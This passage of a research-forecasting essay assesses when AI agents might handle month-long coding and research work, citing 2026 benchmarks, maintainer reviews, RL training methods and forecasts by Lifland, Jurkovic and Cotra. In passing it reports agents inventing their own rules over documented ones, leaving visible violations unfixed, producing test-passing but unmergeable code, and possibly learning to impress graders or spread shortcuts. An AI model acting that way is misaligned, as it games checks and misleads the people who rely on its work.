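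Agents do worst when the user doesn't know the answer either. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like the payment example, in which agents could discover every requirement from the project. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of them with full instructions, but only 11% on its first attempt with partial ones. That rose to 30% when it had up to four attempts and the user complained after each failure. Asking three other models to plan first didn't raise their success rates.

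The researchers hid most of the requirements, so these figures don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests. The causes of failure are more informative. In 25 of the 100 failed runs they reviewed, the agent had made up its own rule in place of one the project documented. In another 21, the violation appeared in the output of the agent's trial run, but the agent didn't fix it.

### When the requirements change

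A user can also reveal or change requirements during the work. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) simulated a demanding senior developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements along the way. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of 75 tasks with full instructions, but only 27% with this simulated user. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) found instead that success across 12 models rose from 40% with all the requirements at the start to 52% when they came in stages, and to 64% when the user also reported failures.

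The difference probably comes from what the user holds back. In Feng and colleagues' tasks, each new request extended earlier work, so the agent could concentrate on one step at a time. The demanding developer often gave details about a piece of work only after the agent had done it, and sometimes never mentioned a necessary requirement. A research team might do better to give an agent one clear request a week than a long specification on the first day, as long as the later requests don't undo the earlier ones.

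Agents had trouble keeping everything working even when requests came in stages. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 11.4% of the requirements that agents had met failed a later check. When a stage failed, agents fully repaired it within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), new requirements sometimes conflicted with old ones, and stronger agents struggled to handle these conflicts and to preserve features that already worked.

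### What users say about the newest models

In September 2026, OpenAI said that earlier models sometimes lost track of the original task when given new requirements, and that GPT-6 Astra could take them in without doing so. But a user complained in the newsletter Creator Economy that it ignored some rules in a written format for podcast production, even after the user simplified them.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. Many users thought it was intelligent but had poor judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to new models in the newsletter thezvi, wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. At Every, a company that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested it switched back to it, and staff said it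 stopped too early when building complete programs.

Other users liked the model. One said it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Several gave it narrow tasks and had another model supervise it, so it didn't have to interpret a vague request.

These are reports from people who chose to comment, not measurements, and the benchmarks above tested GPT-6 Astra but not its successor. But TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1% of especially difficult prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. When TechRadar's reporter changed one dinner in a week's meal plan, the model kept to the original budget and ingredients without a reminder. The user reports and OpenAI's figures could both be right, because a model can get better at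 following stated rules without getting better at guessing unstated ones.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to describe the finished result and say which decisions belong to the user. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to ask before a major change of scope. Developers can also let the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

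### Does skill on long tasks carry over to vague ones?

Lifland expected that once AI could do long, difficult projects with clear feedback, vague ones would not be much harder, because long projects already have many vague parts. Jurkovic thought it plausible that training on easily checked tasks would also help with others. The professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who contributed to the same forecast, expected this step to take three to six times as long. They stressed that an agent would need memory to handle the wishes of dozens of people, which are hard to read and keep changing. Lifland also had doubts, because progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him without a matching effect on real work. He thought AI might keep improving on such tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what worked.

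The 2026 results suggest that the skill carries over best when the user knows the answer and will give it. In Li and colleagues' tests, models that understood the client's requirements better also tended to complete more projects. The skill seems much harder to carry over to requirements that nobody has stated, since GPT-5.6 Sol could complete most of Liu and colleagues' tasks once it had full instructions.

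Memory problems, which FutureSearch emphasizes, explain only some of the failures. In the failures with the demanding developer, forgotten requirements were about as common as technical bugs. But in tasks like the payment example, agents often failed even though they had the evidence, and better memory wouldn't have fixed that. None of these experiments involved dozens of users. The closest was the earlier test with conflicting requests from two users, in which even a single agent that could see both requests often failed to satisfy them.

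## Can it judge quality when no test gives the answer?

AI agents are worse at judging quality than at passing tests, and they seem to be worst at choosing research ideas. An agent that knows exactly what the user wants still has to decide whether its work is good enough. In the training-set project, tests can show that a converter produces the right format, but not whether another engineer will be able to change it later, whether the trial model scored high because of good data or a leak, or whether the team should have spent the month on something else.

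A superhuman coder has to get the converter right, because the best engineer at an AI company writes code that other people can build on. It also has to know when to distrust a score, because Lifland and Jurkovic's definition covers implementing experiments, and an engineer who hands over a good result caused by a bug has not implemented the experiment properly. The definition leaves out research taste, which includes choosing how to spend the month. The boundary is unclear in practice, since an engineer with only three weekend runs on the cluster also has to choose between experiments.

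### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a full reading of the code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time.

METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed the tests. They looked for missing functions, too few new tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and code that was hard to read or maintain. None of the 15 was ready to use, and every one had at least three of these faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the developers had taken to do a whole task. This estimate was based on rough guesses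 by people who had not written the original code.

The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard for the agent. Its time horizon was about an hour, so a 38% success rate on 1.3-hour tasks is roughly what we would expect. The low score came from grading that required more than working code.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several symbols. The developer counted the characters with a function the project already had, while the agent wrote its own helper to find every boundary between characters. The extra helper does no harm at first, but anyone who later changes how the project counts characters has to find and update the code in both places.

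A better harness could have prevented many of the other faults. Formatting is easy to check automatically, and it takes one sentence to tell an agent to write documentation. METR made a similar point and added that the two projects had unusually high standards.

For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes by five AI models. The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with the projects' own tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

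The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

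METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But each agent had only one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, as a human developer normally would, so METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's models might do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. But when METR's maintainers looked at failed attempts at 27 of the problems, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In this sample, the tests overstated agents' performance far more often than they understated it.

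Comparing models is more useful for predicting future progress. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models. Passing more tests therefore doesn't automatically bring better code. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality, so developers can evidently improve it.

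### What untidy code costs over a month

Untidy code costs little in a task that ends the same day, but on a month-long project the agent has to keep building on it. Suppose each day's work makes every later day slower by a share d. A project that should take n days then takes

((1 + d)^n − 1) / d

days. If d is 5%, a five-day project takes five and a half days, which few people would notice. A 20-day project takes 33 days. An agent that started out 30 times as fast as the best engineer would finish it only about 18 times as fast, assuming the engineer's code stayed clean. If d is 1%, the 20-day project takes 22 days, but a six-month project of 120 working days takes 230.

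These rates are invented, and an agent could keep the slowdown from compounding by stopping to tidy up. But the 1% agent and the 5% agent would score almost the same on a benchmark whose tasks last a few hours, even though they would perform very differently over a month.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents have more trouble with their own code than with other people's. Hidden bugs probably explain much of this, but the results don't separate the effects of bugs from those of poor structure. Carlini's compiler project broke often in its later stages, which is what engineers usually see when a program's structure no longer suits its size. Greenblatt had to ask his agents to clean up the code. A harness could make that request every evening, but the agent would still have to judge which parts were worth cleaning up.

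Readable code might matter less once only agents have to read it, because they read much faster than people and repetition isn't a problem for them. METR thought this somewhat unlikely, because good structure and documentation become more useful as a project grows. Agents that start each session from notes also depend on clear code, as newcomers to a project do.

### Can an agent tell whether a result is real?

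Some judgements about results can be checked by running more experiments. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in the NanoGPT contest. If none of them had helped, and each had a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, about 32 would have looked good. If the agent tested those 32 again, on average fewer than two would pass. An agent that knows this and has the budget to retest doesn't need much judgement to avoid mistaking luck for improvement.

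Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the same mistake affects every run. Leaked test questions would raise the trial model's score each time, and the repeats would only make the agent more confident. The engineer has to notice that the score is too good for such a small model and look for the cause. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's November report lists reliable results, research judgement, experiment planning and software quality among the things agents still struggle with.

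A wrong result can do more harm than a late one, so this part of the job matters more than it may seem. If the company trains its next model on a leaked dataset, it pays for the training run and may then believe the inflated scores.

### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models' judgement on tasks for which no program could supply the answer. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored, and another was to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

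Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgement. The designer has to pick an ability worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and make sure people would learn something new from the result. METR's researchers do this for a living, so their opinion is worth taking seriously, though it must also reflect what METR happened to need. The philosophy task is less relevant here, because a model could be a poor judge of arguments about ethics and still review a training pipeline well.

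The evaluation designs are getting better. METR rated some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, because a design can be competent and still not be worth anyone's time to run.

The ratings have no unit like hours of human work, so it is hard to tell how fast this improvement is. Unlike with time horizons, we can't count the doublings that remain. Matt Putz, who contributed to the METR post, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

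METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described a similar contrast earlier in the year. It cited agents' success on MirrorCode but found them significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement. The report drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

A July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separates engineering from research judgement more clearly. It introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent takes on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its work. The agent can't have read the answer during training, and the graders know the problem as well as anyone. In two such tests, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress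 on the research questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already found one answer may undervalue a different route. But Greenblatt got a similar result on an AI research task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology article about the same study, argues that success on easily verified tasks has encouraged speculation that AI will soon automate its own development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

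For a superhuman coder, the shadow evaluations are better news than their headline suggests, because the agents completed the engineering.

### Who had the ideas at OpenAI?

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) credited people with every idea they considered central, though AI had helped implement those ideas.

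Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, the researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

This is a small change in one part of the company. It also rests on people's memories of who thought of what, which are unreliable even in conversations between humans. And supplying an idea is different from knowing which idea to pursue. If Codex offers ten suggestions and a researcher picks the one that works, the researcher has still made the judgment. In the NanoGPT contest, most of the two best models' ideas were acceptable, yet the models' progress soon stalled.

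OpenAI's researchers disagree about how long their advantage over AI will last. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer. Others said that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before using it on a larger scale.

Poor taste in choosing experiments would limit what a company gained from a superhuman coder. Suppose the company can run 100 large experiments a month, and that ten of them improve the model when good researchers choose them, but only five when agents do. If computing power limits the number of experiments, writing the code 30 times as fast would not increase the number of improvements in either case.

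### Will judgement follow from checkable work?

One view is that training on work that programs can check will also teach judgement, though with some delay. Over a long enough task, bad structure leads to failed tests, so training on such tasks rewards code that the agent can still change a week later. Even in 2025, METR saw agents make decent though incomplete progress on documentation and the other softer goals, and suggested that these skills might be improving as fast as the core coding skills while lagging behind them. The better evaluation designs and OpenAI's conversations with Codex also fit this view.

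If this view is right, the lag should stay about the same length. Maintainers would accept more of the agents' code as test scores rose, and METR's staff would probably start using some AI-designed evaluations within a year or two.

The opposing view is that judgement will fall further behind, because feedback on it is slow and disputed. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures had sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. On this view, agents could pass the tests on month-long tasks while maintainers still rejected much of their code and researchers still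 chose all the experiments.

METR's maintainer study is the most direct evidence on the trend, but it is inconclusive. The models' scores with maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their benchmark scores, which supports the view that judgement is falling behind. But the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only the models that were the best of their time. METR treats this as weak evidence.

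Disputed feedback is probably a smaller obstacle than slow feedback. The maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, so a single verdict isn't very reliable, but the noise averages out over many verdicts. If maintainers accept 68% of one developer's changes and 34% of another's, the better developer will be ahead after 15 verdicts on each about 96% of the time. A company could collect that many in a day or two.

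If a research direction takes three months to show whether it works, one researcher working on one direction at a time needs nearly four years to get 15 results. A company can try many directions at once, but each one uses computing power, and the lessons may be out of date by the time the company learns them. Language models could judge a direction immediately, but in METR's philosophy task, models graded arguments less well than people did. A judge with a consistent bias would also pass it on to every agent trained on its verdicts, and more verdicts would not remove it.

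Code quality will therefore probably follow test scores fairly closely, while skill at choosing research directions will probably lag well behind. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least a median researcher's taste, which looks optimistic given the evidence from 2026.

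## Can training teach month-long skills when month-long feedback is scarce?

Training can probably teach most of the skills that month-long coding needs, because much of what a model learns on short tasks carries over to longer ones and tests can score unfinished software. Neither helps much with decisions whose effects appear weeks later. In the training-set project, a format that doesn't record where each example came from would look fine until the third week. To train a model directly on decisions like that, developers would have to wait until the end of each attempt, which would give them only one score to train on.

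### One score for a month of work

Suppose a company trains a model on 2,000 month-long coding tasks, with eight attempts at each, and its agents work ten times as fast as a person. Each attempt takes 16 hours, so one pass through the tasks takes 256,000 agent-hours, or about 29 years of running time spread over many machines. That produces 16,000 pass-or-fail scores. On tasks that take a person an hour, the same running time would produce 2.56 million scores.

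Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of gotree cost $251, so 16,000 similar runs would cost about $4 million, which a leading AI company can afford. But training alternates between having the model attempt tasks and adjusting it based on the results, so 100 rounds of 16-hour attempts would take at least 67 days, however many machines the company had. If each attempt included three weekend-long runs on a cluster, 100 rounds would take nearly two years. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

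Each score also contains very little information. An agent that takes a step every seven seconds would take more than 8,000 steps in 16 hours, and a failing score doesn't show which step was the mistake. According to *The Horizon Gap*, working out which steps caused the result has become the central technical problem in training models for long tasks.

Many attempts would teach the model nothing, because common training methods such as GRPO learn only from differences in score between attempts at the same task. If the model makes eight attempts at each task and each has a 5% chance of success, all eight would fail on 66% of tasks. With a 23% chance, roughly what METR's curve implies for the best models on month-long tasks, all eight would fail on only 12%. The strongest models may be just good enough to learn from clearly specified month-long tasks, but they would fail far more often on vague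 ones.

### What Cotra and Ngo expected

Ajeya Cotra put the cost of slow feedback into a formula in 2020. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the computation needed to train a model is

F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per second of working time, and P is the number of adjustable values in the model. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much working time it takes to tell whether one version of the model is doing better than another. K × P^α is the number of stretches of length H the model has to practise on. If nothing else changes, moving from feedback every minute to every work-month multiplies the computation needed for training by 9,600.

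Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her median was about 10^31 operations if the effective horizon was around half a minute, 3 × 10^34 if it was around nine hours, and 10^38 if it was around a year. She called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one version of the effective-horizon model, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. Raising that share from 20% to 80% cuts the effective horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes.

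So far, the evidence favours the low end of that range, at least for coding. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%. Tripling every year for six years multiplies efficiency by about 700. Cotra's underestimate mattered much more to the forecast than the choice of horizon.

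In a June 2025 reply to an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Greenblatt wrote that companies would soon use 10^27 operations in a training run. With a 700-fold efficiency gain, such a run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 operations at 2020 efficiency, a fourteenth of Cotra's lowest median. If the best models of late 2026 used around that much, they learned to do some week-long tasks without the enormous amount of computation that week-long feedback would require. This doesn't refute Cotra, because the model she had in mind would also learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and today's models don't.

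In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on the same idea. His term "t-AGI" means an AI that does better at most kinds of mental work than the majority of experts could if they had time t for each task. His examples for one month include founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field and writing a new operating system. He expected progress up the scale to be hard because long tasks take models further from what they saw in training, and because training on them takes more computation and calendar time.

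In the comments on the post, Ngo guessed that the length of tasks AI can do would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every 5.4 months. METR has measured a doubling every 4.3 months since 2023, though only on tasks like its own. There is less support for the idea that a single length describes what a system can do. Agents have built a prototype operating system, while OpenAI's agents still fail most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Ngo did say that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once. One commenter thought that what a person does during the month matters more than its length. In that commenter's view, AI might soon follow a 10,000-page story easily, but a month of work on a new kind of laser sensor requires building up ideas that nobody has written down. The ports and research tasks of 2026 fit that distinction quite well.

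### Scoring the work before it is finished

Developers can get more than one score from an attempt by running the tests as the agent works. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *SWE-MILE*. Their score for a bug repair is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed, minus 0.1 if it has broken anything that used to work, minus half the share of working tests it has broken. The reward for each step is the change in this score. An edit that fixes two of four failing tests earns 0.5, and one that then breaks 20 of 200 working tests loses 0.15. The agent gets the 0.15 back if it repairs them, so it gains nothing by breaking things to fix them. The tests run in the background on a second copy of the software and added only about two seconds to each attempt.

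The table compares this with two other kinds of training. In SWE-TRACE, a language model grades the attempt against a list of criteria for that task. In the first two benchmarks, the agent changes existing software, and in the third it builds a whole codebase from a description.

| What the model learned from | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.6 | 30.8 | 25.7 |
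| Final result only (GRPO) | 58.2 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| Final result and a model's grades (SWE-TRACE) | 60.5 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Final result and test progress (SWE-MILE) | 63.8 | 39.3 | 33.1 |

Training on test progress helped most, and it also cut the average number of turns agents needed on SWE-bench Pro to 78, compared with 112 after training on final results alone. But when Cui and colleagues gave the intermediate scores too much weight, performance fell, perhaps because the model explored less. On a month-long project, overweighting these scores could also favour code that passes the next test over a structure that makes later work easier.

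These attempts were also very short, averaging five and a half minutes of text generation, even though the paper calls the tasks long-horizon. The method passes some credit back to the steps before an improvement, but a step ten actions before a repair gets only 7% as much credit as the repair, and a step 100 actions before it gets practically none. A good decision about the format in week one would therefore get practically no credit for the trouble it prevented in week three.

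A model acting as a grader could reward such a decision on the day the agent made it, since a grader can read a design before there is anything to test. This makes graders more promising for vague projects than the table suggests. But graders have to be good judges, which METR's philosophy task gave reason to doubt, and an agent can learn to write designs that impress the grader.

Another approach is to restart failed attempts partway through. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saved the agent's files and conversation after every turn. When the attempts at a task failed, the same model read the test results, chose an earlier point to return to and wrote a different next move. Each group of eight attempts consisted of two from the start and three branches from each of those.

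A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 13.9 percentage points higher across three benchmarks than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time. But the savings depend on where the mistake is. Branching from day 18 of a 20-day project saves 90% of the work, while branching from day 2 saves only 10%.

### Where could long practice tasks come from?

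Public software history is the obvious source of training tasks. Developers take a codebase as it was before some change, ask the agent to make the change, and run the project's own tests. Cui and colleagues used 1,952 such tasks in Python. To make a month-long task, a company could take the codebase from a month before a major release and ask the agent to build everything the release added. The history would supply the finished code and the tests, but usually not the discussions, rejected designs or informal remarks from colleagues. The model's pretraining data may also have included the released version.

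Building a codebase from an empty folder is closer to a whole project, and Cui and colleagues used 3,675 such tasks. Each task came with hundreds or thousands of tests, so the agents practised building large programs without having to decide what the programs should do.

To practise that too, agents would need something like an artificial company, with simulated colleagues, old files and conflicting requests. Cotra described a more ambitious version in 2020, in which a population of agents would compete and cooperate in simulated worlds over several years of their own time. The big advantages of an artificial company over a real one are that its staff can answer in seconds and a thousand agents can start from the same situation.

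Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls skills that a model can practise this way "grindable", and thinks being grindable matters as much as whether a program can check the result. A program can easily check whether an agent has bought the right item online, yet AI has improved more slowly at using websites than at coding. Patel thinks this is because a shop would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, so developers have to build copies of websites and office software, which takes a lot of labour.

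That labour is getting cheaper, because agents can now rebuild some complex programs, which is also good practice for them. Inventing realistic work for a simulated company is harder. The FutureSearch forecasters warned in 2025 that if training required artificial tasks on large codebases, generating them could be "a huge challenge". An agent would learn from a simulation to look for test sets under old names only if the simulation contained problems of that kind, and real projects have many problems that nobody thought to include.

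### Does practice on short tasks carry over?

If skills learned on short tasks carry over, developers may need to train on very few long ones. Cotra gave several reasons this could happen. A model that learns to add numbers of many lengths will probably learn the rules of addition, which also work on longer numbers. Some long-term habits, perhaps including keeping a record of decisions, are simple enough to learn from a handful of examples. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota beat strong players even though it was trained to look only about two minutes ahead, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

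Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, made a similar argument in the discussion of Ngo's post. He expected developers to train mostly on short tasks, with a little fine-tuning on longer ones. He thought this would reduce the computation needed to about 10^29 operations, from the roughly 10^36 he believed Cotra and others had in mind.

But practice doesn't always carry over, even between coding benchmarks. In the SPROUT experiment, ordinary GRPO raised the model's success rate on one benchmark from 62.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it on the other two, from 37.2% to 33.6% and from 49.4% to 39.3%. Training with branches improved results on all three, so the problem was at least partly the method. Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse when developers train them on short contexts and then use them on long ones. He takes this as a hint that short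 practice doesn't automatically produce long-term skill.

Some forecasters go further than Cotra and expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. The step from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require an agent to start keeping notes or checking its own work. An agent that can finish a one-month project already does both, and a two-month project mostly requires doing more of the same. In April 2025, Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth in horizons would accelerate for this reason, and Jurkovic gave 40%. Both gave a 10% chance that it would slow. In their model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if growth accelerates, and 10% more if it slows.

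Lifland and Jurkovic also cautioned that while two-month tasks may be only slightly harder than one-month tasks for people, this may not hold for AI systems, which have relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning. Longer tasks can bring new difficulties, such as untidy code that slows down later work or requirements that change halfway through. Scoring gets more expensive each time task length doubles, so developers would have less feedback just as these difficulties appeared. A month later, Lifland revised the model so that acceleration was less likely at first and became more likely as horizons grew.

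The shorter doubling times since 2024 don't settle the argument, because companies were also spending much more on reinforcement learning. The table assumes the next doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, and shows how much the answer matters.

| Starting point for 80% success | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, on tests like METR's | 13 months | 16 months | 18 months |
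| 16 minutes, on OpenAI's everyday work | 22 months | 33 months | 51 months |

Acceleration would bring the date forward by only a few months on tests, where agents are already close to a work-month. On everyday work, the fastest and slowest cases are almost two and a half years apart. Taken literally, the accelerating version implies that the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because the doubling times add up to ten times the first one. Task length would then no longer limit agents, which is plausible for work they can check as they go but much less so for research.

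### Could reinforcement learning run out of room?

Gains from reinforcement learning could slow once it takes up a large share of the computing budget. If it uses 1% of the budget, a company can increase it tenfold by spending only 9% more in total. If it uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* argues that this is a serious problem for companies if, as Sutskever suggested, reinforcement learning already uses more computation than the first stage of training.

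On this basis, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow during 2026 or 2027. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months and suggested that the doubling time might return to the old seven months. One commenter thought the 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier, slower trend. But METR's November update still gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the headline figures did not yet show a slowdown.

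The limit may still come, especially since longer tasks make each score more expensive. But methods like SPROUT teach the model more per attempt, which has the same effect as adding computing power. A company that cut the time per training step by 39.5% could take about 65% more steps in the same time on the same machines. The limit therefore depends on both the budget and how fast the methods improve.

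### Learning on the job

Even if training before release can teach month-long skills, a model may need to keep learning on the job. In the 2025 essay, Patel compared today's models to a series of saxophone students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves, and the next has to play from written instructions about what went wrong. Patel thought no student would learn the saxophone this way, and that models similarly can't build up skill by passing notes to their successors. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person does.

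Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a neural network on a new task can wipe out old skills, because the network stores its knowledge across all its connections and training adjusts them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Models also need far more examples than people do. Patel's 2026 essay notes that Cursor's code-completion model does learn from its users, but it gets more than 400 million requests a day and uses them all to learn which suggestions people accept. One engineer's month of work would provide only a tiny fraction of that many examples.

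Greenblatt replied that the difference between models and people is one of degree. He thought people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but they are improving at both. He also thought that in software, agents usually failed for other reasons, such as confusion, and that companies would probably automate AI research before models could match the best people at learning on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that even models that never learned this way would be transformative, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

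Anthropic has been more optimistic than Patel. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. By June 2026, Patel still knew of no model that learned different things for different users. Coding agents mostly use notes and summaries to carry over what they have learned.

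Patel finds self-distillation promising. After a week on a project, a model with the whole week in its context window makes better predictions than a fresh copy. Developers can train the fresh copy to make the same predictions, which puts some of the week's lessons into its weights. This needs no test at the end, and the copy gets a signal from every word instead of one score per attempt. But it can learn only what the first model worked out, including any wrong conclusions. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, a user might work with an AI for a week and approve the result, and the model would then absorb what it had learned.

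An AI company has an easier problem than Patel's, because its agents would all work on the same few codebases and could pool what they learned. In a single week, 3,000 agents would gain a great deal of experience with the company's pipelines. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that specialising in a company's own projects would take only 1.7 and 0.4 months of progress respectively, since fine-tuning a model for a particular use is usually quick. Kokotajlo says AI 2027 depicts something similar, with a company retraining its model on recent work every week and later every day. The company would have to check that work carefully before training on it, because if one agent got away with a shortcut, all 3,000 could be using it by the following week.

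## Could developers get there without AI speeding up the research?

People could probably build a superhuman coder without AI help in their research, but it would take them years longer, and none of the leading AI companies works that way. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so AI help will probably have a large effect on when a superhuman coder arrives. There is little evidence that any step is impossible without it.

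Help here means that AI does part of the research, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try. It doesn't include using a model to train another, such as by grading its work, or selling AI to pay for more computers, because a company could do both even if its researchers never used AI.

### How far there was to go

In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how many months it would take to reach a superhuman coder if AI progress continued at its 2024 pace. They started from an AI that had mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, by scoring about as well as the best person could in eight hours per task. The table gives their median estimates of the months needed to reach each milestone.

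| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear feedback | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised company projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
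| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected the longest delay at the step where agents no longer have tests and clear instructions. Evidence from 2026 fits their view better, since agents have ported huge codebases but still fail most of OpenAI's everyday research tasks. Nobody was confident about this step, though, and Lifland's 80% interval for it ran from less than a month to almost four years.

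The sums are lower than the median forecasts for the total time, because each gap could turn out much longer than its median but only a few months shorter. If two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months, for example, their medians add up to 12 months. But if the gaps are independent, their median total is 37 months, because one long gap is enough to make the total long. If both gaps always came out short, medium or long together, the median total would be 12 months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, so their median total is higher than the sum of the medians, though probably by much less than in the independent example.

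### How AI help shortens the wait

The forecast treats AI help as a progress multiplier that grows as AI gets closer to being a superhuman coder. If f is the share of the total gap that AI has crossed, the speed of algorithmic progress compared with 2024 is

v = v₀ × (v₁/v₀)^f

Here v₀ is the speed when AI masters RE-Bench and v₁ is the speed when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI help speeds up only the half that comes from algorithms, so the overall pace is (1 + v)/2.

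This example uses Lifland's 42.5 months for the whole gap, a starting speed of 1.2 and his median final speed of 8.5. At the 2024 pace, each quarter of the gap would take 10.6 months.

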